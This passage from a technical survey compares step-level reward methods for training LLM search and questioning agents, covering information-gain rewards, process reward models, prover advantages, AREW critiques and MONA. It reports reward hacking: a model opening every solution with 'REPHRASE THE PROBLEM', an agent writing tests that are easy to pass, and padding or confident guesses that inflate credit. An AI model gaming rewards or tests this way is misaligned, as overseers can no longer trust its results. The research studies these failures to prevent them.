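so training makes the agent ask more, although it still uses the replies badly. The additional replies then give it more chances to learn to use them.

If the trainer measures the agent's own belief instead, the probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.55, for a gain of 0.095. The derivative is then −0.04, so the agent still learns to ask less. At 50% reliability, the gain would be zero. When the agent tracks beliefs poorly, this reward therefore fails to reflect the question's value, much as the outcome reward does.

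Rewarding information gain can teach an agent to ask too much. If the penalty for asking were 0.55 instead of 0.1, asking would not be worthwhile even for an agent that always followed the reply. With the frozen model's gain included, however, the derivative for that agent would be 1 − 0.5 − 0.55 + 0.07 = +0.02, so training would make it ask more often. A trainer could avoid this by reducing the weight on the gain to zero once the agent uses replies well.

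### Whose belief the reward measures

IGPO uses the current policy's own belief, but the coupling is slightly looser than in the two-step example. Each turn begins with the agent's reasoning about the previous results. If the agent writes a correct interpretation of a result, the correct answer becomes more probable and the turn earns credit. The reward can therefore train belief tracking as well as searching, provided the agent sometimes writes a good interpretation.

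*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) measures the gain with a frozen reference model, a copy of the initial policy that the trainer already keeps in memory to penalize the policy for moving too far from it. According to Dou, using a frozen model keeps the reward from drifting during training and makes it reproducible. The model calculates the answer's probability from only the question and the documents the agent has opened, without the agent's reasoning. The reward can therefore credit a useful document that the agent then misreads, but it cannot credit a good interpretation.

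Dou trained Qwen2.5-3B to choose documents from a fixed set and answer questions from HotpotQA. Both GRPO and CIGPO reached a word-overlap score of 0.43 after 50 updates. GRPO then collapsed. By update 150, all its test answers broke the required format, and in the training logs at update 200 every rollout received the same penalty of −2, which left no advantage to learn from. CIGPO's score rose to 0.518. This shows that varied rewards can keep training going, but it provides little evidence about belief tracking. Dou used groups of only two rollouts, which may have made the collapse more likely, and did not compare the frozen model with the policy's own belief.

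Xie and colleagues made a more direct comparison by changing only the teacher in the training setup. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Policy | Frozen copy of the policy | Qwen3-4B trained with TIPS | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 |

The trained Qwen3-4B was the better search agent, but with it as the teacher, the 7B model scored well below the 37.3 that ordinary PPO achieved. Xie and colleagues conclude that a teacher's similarity to the policy matters more than its strength. *Scaling of Search and Learning* cites an earlier finding that shaping with another policy's value function was harmful. However, different teachers can produce log-probability changes of very different sizes, so if α stayed the same, the extra reward may have been outside the range that works well.

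They also found that refreshing the frozen copy about every 200 updates worked better than keeping the initial one for all 500, although both beat PPO. Using a later copy of the policy improved TRACE by only half a point. Measuring the gain with a model somewhat better than the original may therefore help, but neither experiment started with an agent known to misuse evidence. To test whether a frozen or stronger model breaks the coupling, a trainer could start from one of Zou and colleagues' self-locked agents and change only the model that measures the gain.

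### Learning to play Twenty Questions

The policy's own belief can be good enough to train on. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to identify a secret word by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Their method, ΔBelief-RL, rewards a question by

0.1 × max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0)

where bₜ is the probability that the policy gives to the secret word after turn t. The agent also earns a reward for guessing the word, and penalties discourage repeated questions and long games.

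The first check tested the Qwen3 models' belief tracking separately from their questions by having them read games played by the larger model DeepSeek-V3.2. The Qwen3 models gave the secret word a higher probability as the replies accumulated, and the rise was greater in games that DeepSeek won. In the second check, the agent sampled eight questions per turn, and a program that knew the secret word chose the question that most raised the word's probability. This increased the success rate without further training.

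The table shows the percentage of test games won. StarPO is GRPO with one advantage per rollout.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | StarPO | ΔBelief-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.0 | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 24.4 | 33.7 |

The training also helped on other tasks. The 4B model scored 28.5 percentage points higher than its StarPO counterpart at solving murder mysteries and 11.1 points higher in simulated customer service.

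These agents had already had supervised training and could make some use of replies, so the results do not show that ΔBelief-RL can teach an agent that ignores replies to use them. The 4B model's belief in the secret word rose faster during a game after ΔBelief-RL training than before it, but the 1.7B model's did not, so the smaller model's success must have another explanation, such as repeating fewer questions. ΔBelief-RL also compares each turn with the same turn in other rollouts, while StarPO compares whole rollouts, so some of the difference in their results may come from assigning credit turn by turn.

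### Comparing turns and choosing branches

IGPO standardizes the gains of all turns together, although early and late searches may have very different typical gains. Suppose that first searches usually gain 0.5 and second searches 0.1. A second search that gains 0.2 is better than usual, but IGPO would probably score it below average. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *A2TGPO*, which makes three changes:

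- It compares each gain only with gains at the same turn number in other rollouts of the same question.
- It divides the sum of a turn's standardized gain and the later ones by the square root of their number. A sum of nine independent gains would otherwise vary three times as much as a single gain.
- It lets the policy change more after a turn with a high gain and less after one with a low gain, by adjusting PPO's clipping range.

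Chen and colleagues report that A²TGPO improves on existing methods by an average of 1.75 points across three models on questions that combine several facts, and by 1.69 points on simpler ones. They describe a version of IGPO that standardizes gains and final scores together. In Wang and colleagues' tests with the 7B model, a similar version scored 58.7, compared with 60.2 for the final method. If Chen and colleagues compared A²TGPO with the weaker version, that choice may explain part of any advantage over IGPO.

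Another option is to use the gain to decide which rollouts to collect, as in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The method, IGRPO, grows a tree of searches and gives each unfinished history h a value, val(h), which is the average of the correct answer's current probability and the latest rise in that probability. The chance of continuing from a history is proportional to exp(k × val(h)), where the constant k sets how strongly the method favours informative histories. With k = 5, a history with a value of 0.6 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be continued as one with a value of 0.2.

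Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough continuations at each stage, a rollout o appears with probability proportional to

π(o) × exp(k V(o))

where π(o) is its probability under the policy and V(o) is the sum of the values along the way. Because k is positive, rollouts rich in information become more common in the training data. IGRPO then updates the policy with GRPO's usual advantages, based on final answers. It does not correct for the altered sampling with inverse weights as TreeHCA does, so it no longer follows the policy gradient of the original reward.

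IGRPO improved average accuracy over the strongest competing method by 2.9% with a 3B model and 1.8% with a 7B model. Its additional informative rollouts, like TreeHCA's extra branches, can help belief tracking but do not reinforce searches whose results the agent ignores. IGRPO also measures the gain with the current policy, so it may miss informative histories if the agent reads evidence poorly.

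### Information gain and value of information

Information can change a belief without changing any decision. Suppose that an agent gives the likelier of two diagnoses a probability of 0.7. Test A moves this to 0.6 or 0.8 with equal chance. The uncertainty of a belief b in bits is

H(b) = −b log₂ b − (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

and the expected information gain is the uncertainty before the test minus the average uncertainty after it:

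0.881 − (0.971 + 0.722) / 2 = 0.035 bits

For an agent with correct beliefs, this is also the average rise in the base-2 log-probability of the true diagnosis. But the agent's best guess is the same after either result and is right 70% of the time with or without the test, so the test's value of information is zero.

Now compare test B, which lowers the belief to 0.4 one time in ten and otherwise raises it to 0.73.

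| Test | Information gain | Accuracy after the test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.035 bits | 70% |
| B | 0.031 bits | 72% |

A reward for information gain is higher for test A than for test B, even though only test B can change the diagnosis. Adding the outcome reward can correct this ranking if the weight on information gain is small enough.

Rewarding information gain helps when evidence accumulates. Two independent tests like A can together lower the belief to 0.49, just low enough to change the best guess. The pair raises accuracy by about half a percentage point, and the gain reward immediately credits the first test for its part. The gain reward does not help with the first of two clues that are useless alone, such as the two file formats, unless the trainer also passes back credit from later turns. IGPO passes back this credit, while CIGPO and ΔBelief-RL reward each turn only for its own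 gain.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) rewards something closer to the value of information. It trains one model to search and uses another to answer. After each search, the second model answers from the evidence so far, and the first model's reward is the change in the answer's score. Test A would earn zero on average if the answering model always gave its best guess. However, a single answer's score is noisier than a probability, and good evidence earns nothing if the answering model cannot use it.

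### The need for a known answer

IGPO, TIPS and the methods based on them need the correct answer during training. Outcome rewards often do too, but a gain reward also needs the exact wording to calculate the answer's probability. Wang et al. and Auzina et al. both list this as a limitation, especially for open-ended tasks with many good answers.

Ambiguous questions cause the same problem on a small scale. One training question was who wrote *Childhood*, with Leo Tolstoy as the reference answer. The agent found a memoir with the same title by Nathalie Sarraute, which was also a valid answer, but the turn received a gain of −0.81. IGPO did better than GRPO on 48.3% of test questions and worse on 3.6%, and Wang and colleagues consider such cases the main reason for the worse results. TIPS can accept several answers because its potential adds up their probabilities, but someone has to list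 them first.

*InfoPO* (2026) computes a reward without using the correct answer, by measuring how much a reply changes the agent's next action. It compares the action's probability when the reply is visible with its probability when the reply is masked. On average, this reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. In the two-step example, an agent that always follows the reply would earn one bit for asking, and one that follows it 55% of the time would earn only 0.007 bits. An agent that always does the opposite would also earn one bit, so the reward can be equally high for good and bad belief tracking. InfoPO therefore combines the information reward with the outcome reward, and gives the information reward more weight when outcomes in a group hardly vary.

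*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026) rewards the agent when later observations confirm its stated beliefs. The method stores a belief until an observation confirms or refutes it. The reward trains belief tracking directly, but only on facts that the agent eventually observes.

*PAIR* (Kim, In et al., 2026) trains a small model to predict from a language model's internal activity whether a step is correct. The small model needs labelled examples once, before reinforcement learning, but no correct answers after that. The paper found that simple predictors based on the language model's hidden states (its internal representation of the text) mostly detected whether a step agreed with the history. When the history contained an error, these predictors tended to score a step that repeated the error above one that corrected it. Using their scores as a reward would teach an agent to persist in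 its mistakes. PAIR also uses information about which parts of the text the language model attends to, and this information was less sensitive to earlier errors.

### Irrelevant facts, leaks and padding

Most irrelevant facts earn no reward when the gain is measured on the correct answer, because they should not make that answer more probable. But a language model's probabilities can shift just because the transcript contains more text. *IG-Search* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the answer's log-probability given the real search results with its average given randomly chosen results. This cancels out any shift that would occur whatever the results were.

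A search can also earn a large gain by finding a page of leaked benchmark answers, because the correct answer then becomes much more probable. Wang and colleagues tested whether IGPO's agents reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. They took questions that both IGPO and GRPO had answered correctly, removed the final answers and had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer them from the remaining reasoning. With the 7B models, Gemini was right 92% of the time for IGPO and 89% for GRPO. These results suggest that the reasoning supported the answers, but the test would not detect a leak, because a leaked answer in the reasoning would make Gemini's task easier.

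The training method can also leak the answer. In *Search-E1* (2026), an agent learns to imitate a teacher, which is a copy of the agent with part of a reference solution in its context. When that part was enough to predict the answer, the teacher favoured stopping early, and the agent's searches fell from 2.12 to 1.38 per question. Giving the teacher only the reference solution's search queries avoided this. A model that measures information gain likewise must not have the answer in its context before the agent finds it.

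An agent could also try to raise the probability of the correct answer by writing down a confident guess. Suppose that it gives one of two answers a probability of 0.6, and that writing "the answer is certainly this one" moves the probability to 0.99. If the guess is right, the correct answer's probability rises by 0.39, and if it is wrong, it falls by 0.39. The average change is

0.6 × 0.39 − 0.4 × 0.39 = +0.08

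so a reward based on plain probabilities, as in A²TGPO, would encourage the guess. With log-probabilities, the average change is −1.18, because a confident mistake costs far more than a correct guess earns. In Wang and colleagues' tests, log-probabilities scored 60.2 and plain probabilities 59.4 with the 7B model, though they attribute the difference to numerical stability.

As with TRACE, padding a rollout with useless searches adds no reward if the gains are simply summed. But IGPO standardizes the gains, subtracting the group's mean from each search's gain and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.5, a search with no gain reduces its own credit and that of every earlier turn by 0.6. If the mean is −0.3, the same search adds 0.6 to each, so padding raises credit in groups where the average gain is negative.

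Clipping negative gains to zero, as ΔBelief-RL does, gives the agent another way to earn reward without gaining information. If confusing replies move the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.25 and back, the recovery earns 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07. Auzina and colleagues clip the gains because large negative ones made training unstable. In their experiments, the agent did not exploit the clipping, and it reduced both the length of its games and its repeated questions faster than StarPO, which had a similar penalty for long games. By contrast, when Xie and colleagues tested a variant of TIPS that discarded negative changes, it scored 35.2, below the 37.3 of ordinary PPO.

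## Step judges: process reward models and advantage reweighting

An information-gain reward depends on how far an observation moves some model's belief in the correct answer. A trainer can instead have a judge outside the agent evaluate the step itself. The judge might be a person, a separately trained model, a second policy that tries to finish the task, or a simple rule. It can credit a good question even if the agent fails to use the reply, as long as the evaluation does not depend on what the agent does next.

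### From human labels to automatic ones

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. Work on both began with mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on school-level word problems. Feedback on the final answer alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on the steps, but more of those answers were reached through faulty reasoning.

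In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people mark every step of model-written solutions, and trained a model to predict the marks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the benefit at about 8% over outcome labels, for roughly 0.001% of the computation used in pre-training. Labelling is the main expense. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an assistant for regulatory compliance takes 12 legal reasoning steps to reach a verdict, so each case needs 12 labels instead of one.

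Math-Shepherd, by Wang, Li and others, replaced human annotators with sampling. A language model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score depends on whether those continuations reach the right answer. The score estimates the action value Q under the model that writes the continuations. By 2024, using automatic step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. That year, *Rewarding Progress*, by Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, proposed a different score.

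### Progress under a second policy

Their score uses a second policy μ, called the prover, and measures how much a step changes the prover's chance of success:

A^μ(h, a) = Q^μ(h, a) − V^μ(h)

This is the step's advantage under the prover. A process advantage verifier is a model trained to predict it. During reinforcement learning, the multiplier for a step becomes

Q^π(h, a) + α A^μ(h, a)

where π is the agent's own policy and α sets the prover's weight. If the prover were a copy of the agent, the second term would only multiply the expected gradient by 1 + α.

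The cough example shows what a different prover can add. Suppose the agent may ask two questions but always diagnoses infection. It succeeds 60% of the time whether it starts with the medicine question or the useless sleep question, so outcome training has no reason to prefer either. Now let a prover take over after the first question. If the agent asked about sleep, the prover asks about the medicine itself with probability q. After a reply to the medicine question, the prover is right with probability r. The medicine question's lead over the sleep question is then

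(1 − q)(r − 0.60)

| Prover | q | r | Lead of the medicine question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores replies | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Reads replies well but seldom asks | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Reads replies well and always asks | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |

The first prover is too weak to benefit from the good question, and the third is strong enough to recover from the bad one. Only the second makes the medicine question more common while the agent still ignores the reply. A strict turn limit would make the third prover useful too. If the agent could ask only one question, the prover could not make up for a wasted one, and the lead would be the full 0.24.

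Setlur and colleagues suggest starting with a best-of-K prover, which makes K attempts with the agent's own policy and keeps a successful one if there is any. Its chance of success is

Q^μ = 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K

If two steps give the agent success rates of 5% and 10%, a best-of-4 prover succeeds 19% and 34% of the time, which triples the difference. With K = 128, both rates are nearly 100%, and the difference almost disappears. But a best-of-K prover can only enlarge an existing difference. If the agent ignores replies, it does equally well after either question, and so does the best of its K attempts. The prover must read replies better than the agent does to break the coupling.

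### What the prover does to the gradient

The sum of A^μ over a rollout has mean J(π) − J(μ), the agent's expected reward minus the prover's. If the trainer treated A^μ as an ordinary reward and credited each step with all the progress that followed, the expected gradient would be 1 + α times the outcome gradient. An outcome gradient of zero would stay zero, as with potential-based shaping. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step only with its own progress. Their update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward, which allows it to reinforce a question whose answer the agent cannot yet use.

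They also derive a lower bound on how much one update improves the agent. It grows with the variance of A^μ across the agent's actions, and with the agreement between A^μ and A^π. The variance term comes from a line in the proof that reverses a sign. For α = 1 and a small step size η, expanding the same update directly gives

rise in expected reward ≈ η E[ A^π(h, a)² + A^π(h, a) A^μ(h, a) ]

A prover therefore raises the reward immediately only where its advantages agree with the agent's. For the agent that always diagnoses infection, the agent's advantage A^π is zero for both questions, so asking the better one more often leaves the success rate at 60%. The success rate rises later if the agent learns from the additional replies how to use them in its diagnosis.

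### Tests on mathematics

Setlur and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy task where a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of tokens. With a suitable prover, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, about ten times as efficiently as with outcome rewards alone. Much weaker or much stronger provers gave advantages near zero on most steps and did not help.

They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems. Adding the prover's scores improved accuracy by more than 7% over an outcome reward model and reduced the number of samples needed to about a sixth. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both, although the agents overtook it within a few updates. In a separate test that used the scores to guide a search for solutions, best-of-4 provers did better than best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers.

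These results support the prediction that a prover of intermediate strength works best. But a model receives no new observations while solving a mathematics problem, so the results do not show that a prover can teach an agent to ask questions.

### Steps that only look good

Replacing the prover's advantage A^μ with its action value Q^μ produced a model that began every solution by writing "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". If the prover succeeds 80% of the time both before and after this step, the step scores 0.8 under Q^μ but 0 under A^μ. The model kept the habit and failed to find better solutions. A search agent could also exploit Q^μ with pointless searches, each of which would score highly because earlier searches had already put the agent in a good position.

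Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this failure can occur even when training finds the optimum. They construct a problem in which the policy that maximizes the sum of Q^μ earns at least 1/3 less than the best policy. They also prove that maximizing the sum of any policy μ's advantages gives the same best policy as the original reward, which follows from the identity for J(π) − J(μ). This does not guarantee that gradient training will find that policy, and a policy can still exploit a judge that estimates the advantage badly.

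### Judges for agents that act

A search is harder to judge than a step in a mathematics solution, which is often right or wrong by itself, because the value of a search depends on what information the agent already has. Among recent methods for agents, AgentPRM and SWEET-RL get their scores from separate reward models, and MT-PPO has another language model evaluate each turn. Kim and colleagues object that calling a strong model at every step is slow and expensive, and that such judges often rely on simple criteria such as correct formatting. Tao and colleagues add that a trained judge's scores can drift away from the correctness of the final answer, which is why TRACE uses a frozen model's probabilities.

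Zou and colleagues describe other methods that rely on more structure. CURIO rewards progress in an ideal belief, which requires a list of all possible hidden states. SPA-RL trains a model to divide the final reward among the steps. If that model learned only from an agent that ignores replies, its training data would contain no evidence that good questions matter.

A judge can also discourage belief revision. The hidden-state predictors that Kim and colleagues tested would do this because they favour steps that repeat an earlier error. Their combined predictor, PAIR, addresses this weakness. On the tool-use benchmark ToolBench, it ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a predictor that read the hidden state at the last token.

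### AREW: critiques with three values

Zou and colleagues' remedy for self-locking, AREW (short for advantage reweighting), does not need a calibrated score. It gives each question and each belief update a critique of +1, 0 or −1. The rules depend on the task:

| Task | A question gets +1 if | After an informative reply, a belief update gets +1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Film preferences | neither film is better on every chosen attribute | the estimate moves closer to the user's true weights |
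| MediQ | the patient provides information and the question is new | the scores move at least as far as they would have after "unknown" |
| FloDial | the user answers "yes" | confidence in the true fault rises |

Questions that bring no information get −1. After an uninformative reply in MediQ or FloDial, the agent gets +1 for leaving its belief unchanged. Some of the rules are crude. The MediQ rule for informative replies checks how far the scores move but not whether they move towards the right answer. FloDial gives a "no" a critique of 0, although a "no" can be more informative than a "yes", as in the cough example, where it leaves a good reasoner surer of the cause.

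If a rollout contains P steps with +1 and N steps with −1, AREW gives each step a weight u:

- u = 1/P for a critique of +1
- u = −1/N for a critique of −1
- u = 0 for a critique of 0

These weights add up to zero within the rollout. The trainer then replaces each step's advantage A with

A + λu

where λ sets the strength of the critiques. Suppose that λ is 0.3 and a failed rollout has two good questions and three bad ones, each with an advantage of −0.5. The good questions now get −0.35 and the bad ones −0.60. If the advantages were zero, as they nearly are in the locking regime, the good questions would get +0.15 and the bad ones −0.10, so the critiques would decide which questions become more common.

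The weights come from the gradient of the average log-probability of the +1 steps minus that of the −1 steps, so a rollout must contain at least one step of each kind. If an agent asks ten questions and each has a 5% chance of being good, about 60% of its rollouts contain no good question, and critiques of the questions alone have no effect on those rollouts. Pooling these critiques with critiques of belief updates can supply the missing +1 steps.

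Zou and colleagues compare AREW with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model judges the student's own steps. Distillation adds β log(ν/π) to the advantage, where ν and π are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the step, and β is a weight. Like AREW, distillation gives a signal when outcomes do not. However, a locked student spends most of its time in uninformative conversations, so the teacher rarely judges how it handles good evidence.

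### How accurate the critiques must be

Proposition 4.1 compares an AREW update with an ordinary one. It uses I, the measure of how much a perfect reasoner would learn from the agent's questions. To first order in the step size η,

additional rise in I = η W (2 Acc − 1)

Acc is the weighted share of critiques that are right, and W is the total weight. A critique is right if it has the same sign as the question's true advantage for a perfect reasoner. The additional rise is positive if Acc is above 1/2, zero at 1/2 and negative below it.

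The weighting matters because the weights depend partly on the size of the true advantage. Suppose a judge is right about nine minor questions with a weight of 1 each, but wrong about a decisive one with a weight of 20. Its unweighted accuracy is 90%, but its weighted accuracy is 9/29, or 31%, so its critiques do harm.

The proof of this threshold is approximate. It ignores interactions between turns, although the turns share a network. It also replaces the product of two averages with the average of a product, which generally differs. Increasing I does not necessarily increase reward, because I is defined for a perfect reader of the replies.

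### Whether AREW preserves the reward

Zou and colleagues call their method reward-preserving. It leaves the reward function and the critic's training target unchanged, so the critic doesn't have to predict future critiques. But the update adds a term that is not part of the reward's gradient. Although the weights sum to zero, this term is not a baseline, because each weight depends on the quality of the action it multiplies.

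To see the effect, suppose that an agent asks n questions per rollout and that each one independently gets +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Let one parameter control p, as in the earlier examples. AREW then adds to the expected gradient

λ (1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ)

while paying a reward of λ for every +1 question would add

λ n p(1 − p)

These expressions are identical for two questions. If each +1 question lowers the expected reward by 0.05 and λ is 0.1, AREW still makes such questions more common, just as a bonus added to the reward would.

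With more questions, the two methods differ. At n = 10 and p = 0.5, the bonus adds 2.5λ and AREW adds only about λ. AREW can never add more than λ per rollout, so it gives the agent less reason to collect favourable critiques. But when p is close to 1, the two are nearly equal again, so AREW can also settle on a policy that wastes reward. Reducing λ to zero late in training would let the outcome reward correct this.

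### Results with AREW

The table shows test scores after PPO training, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Qwen, PPO | Question critiques | Both kinds | Llama, PPO | Question critiques | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-G, two attributes | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 | 27.33 | 49.00 | 54.67 |
| PE-G, three attributes | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| PE-F, eight attributes | 30.52 | 39.62 | 47.89 | 55.21 | 55.61 | 61.28 |
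| PE-F, six attributes | 32.03 | 42.10 | 44.47 | 6.00 | 56.91 | 54.65 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 41.67 | 44.33 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 42.00 | 49.00 |

AREW scored higher than PPO in every comparison, though in one case by only 0.4 points. Critiquing only the questions also improved belief tracking in Qwen, as expected from the coupling, because better questions give the agent more evidence to learn from.

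However, part of the gain comes from extra information. On the film tasks, critiques of belief updates use the user's true weights at every turn, while PPO learns only from the final score. Critiques of questions use only the films' known attributes. On the three-attribute version of PE-G, Qwen gained 14 points from critiques of questions and another 48 when critiques of belief updates were added. Llama gained 62 points from critiques of questions alone. A trainer who doesn't know the true weights could therefore still get most of the benefit for Llama, but not for Qwen.

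AREW also helped on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where the agent had learned under PPO to leave repairs to the user. After 70 updates, a 14-billion-parameter agent earned an average reward of 0.50 with AREW and 0.20 with PPO, and it used its own tools more. In a version without a user, a 7-billion-parameter agent also earned more reward with AREW, with fewer tool errors and shorter responses. There, the negative critiques came from failed or repeated tool calls. The positive ones came from the benchmark's evaluator, for example when the agent took an action on the evaluator's list of expected actions, which real customer-service conversations don't have.

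### Wrong critiques, and critiques paid as reward

To test robustness, Zou and colleagues reversed a random share of the critiques. On the three-attribute film task, Qwen scored 80.3 with no reversals, and 40.0, 65.0, 31.3, 22.3 and 30.3 with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the critiques reversed. All of these scores are above PPO's 18.3, but they do not decline steadily, since reversing 10% of the critiques lowered the score more than reversing 20%. At 50% the critiques are random, so the proposition predicts no benefit, yet the score was 12 points above PPO's. The most likely explanation is that results vary a lot between training runs, which makes smaller differences in these experiments hard to interpret.

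They also tried paying the same critiques as additional reward.

| Share reversed | PE-G, three attributes: paid as reward | AREW | FloDial, hard: paid as reward | AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.67 | 80.33 | 33.00 | 36.00 |
| 20% | 32.33 | 65.00 | 28.00 | 29.00 |
| 50% | 18.33 | 30.30 | 21.00 | 23.30 |

Using accurate critiques as reward produced most of AREW's gain, so the critiques themselves matter more than how they enter the update. The large gap at 20% noise would suggest that AREW is better when critiques are noisy, but that gap depends on the 65.0 that stands out in the noise test.

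A further test, in which the researchers changed 30% of the negative critiques to positive, gives clearer evidence about gaming. When they used critiques as reward, the agent ended up with 5.9 times as much text rated positive as negative, but scored only 23.33. With AREW, the ratio was 1.6 and the score was 30.67. This is consistent with the limit on AREW's adjustments, since an agent cannot increase its total credit by collecting more positive critiques. The strength λ still needed careful tuning, because low values failed to free the agent from self-locking and high values made training fast at first and then unstable.

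### Whether step supervision is needed

Jia and colleagues challenge the common view that learning from outcomes is inherently harder. They consider a fixed set of n rollouts, each with only a total reward. The trainer fits a reward for every step so that the steps add up to the observed totals. For any policy, the error in its predicted reward is then at most of order

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R| / δ) / n)

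where H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover the states and actions that the policy would visit.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps rather than whole rollouts. If the data come from choosing randomly between two actions at each of ten steps, a given action at a given step appears in half of the rollouts, while a given sequence of ten actions appears in one out of 1,024. Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within one rollout, but if many rollouts reach the same state by different routes, errors that cancel along one route show up along another.

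This argument no longer applies when an agent's state is its whole transcript, because only one route leads to each transcript. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that treat each token as an action, where step coverage is as hard to achieve as coverage of whole rollouts.

In the theorem, "process supervision" means revealing the reward the agent earned on each step. In the cough example, that reward is zero for every question and 0 or 1 for the diagnosis, so revealing it gives no information beyond the final score. A judge who approves of the medicine question instead estimates that question's advantage. The theorem therefore does not show that such a judge is unnecessary.

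Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison to agents that collect their own data. Their algorithm learns from outcomes using on the order of C_cov d H³ / ε² rollouts, where ε is the allowed shortfall in reward, d describes the complexity of the candidate functions, and C_cov measures how hard it is for one dataset to cover everything that any policy might do. The algorithm fits rewards and values together, because fitting the rewards first can leave the learner stuck, never collecting the data that would correct them.

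They also describe a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of rollouts exponential in d, while learning from step rewards takes about d² / ε². The two results are compatible because C_cov can be exponentially large. C_cov can reach 1,024 for an agent that can ask either of two questions on each of ten turns and whose state is its transcript.

Neither paper analyses PPO or GRPO. Jia and colleagues suggest that any practical advantage of step supervision probably comes from the weaknesses of particular algorithms. Self-locking is such a weakness, because the rollouts may contain enough information to show that a question is valuable to a better reader, but a policy gradient uses only the question's value to the current reader.

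### Removing outcome credit on purpose

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) go further and stop later outcomes from affecting a step's credit. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action lets the agent earn undeserved reward later. In one of their experiments, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA gives each step only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which depends on how useful the overseer expects the step to be. Easy tests then earn nothing from the program's later success, and the model did not learn to write them.

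With this method, the credit for a question also no longer depends on whether the agent can use the reply. The medicine question gets credit if the overseer expects it to help. The final diagnosis still has an immediate reward, so the agent can learn to read replies when making it.

But the overseer now has to recognize a good question in advance. An overseer who doesn't know that the patient's blood-pressure medicine can cause a cough would not prefer the medicine question to the sleep question. Training on outcomes could reveal the difference if the agent reads the replies. The overseer could study past consultations to learn which questions helped, but approval fitted to outcomes could also again reward the multi-step tricks that MONA is meant to exclude.
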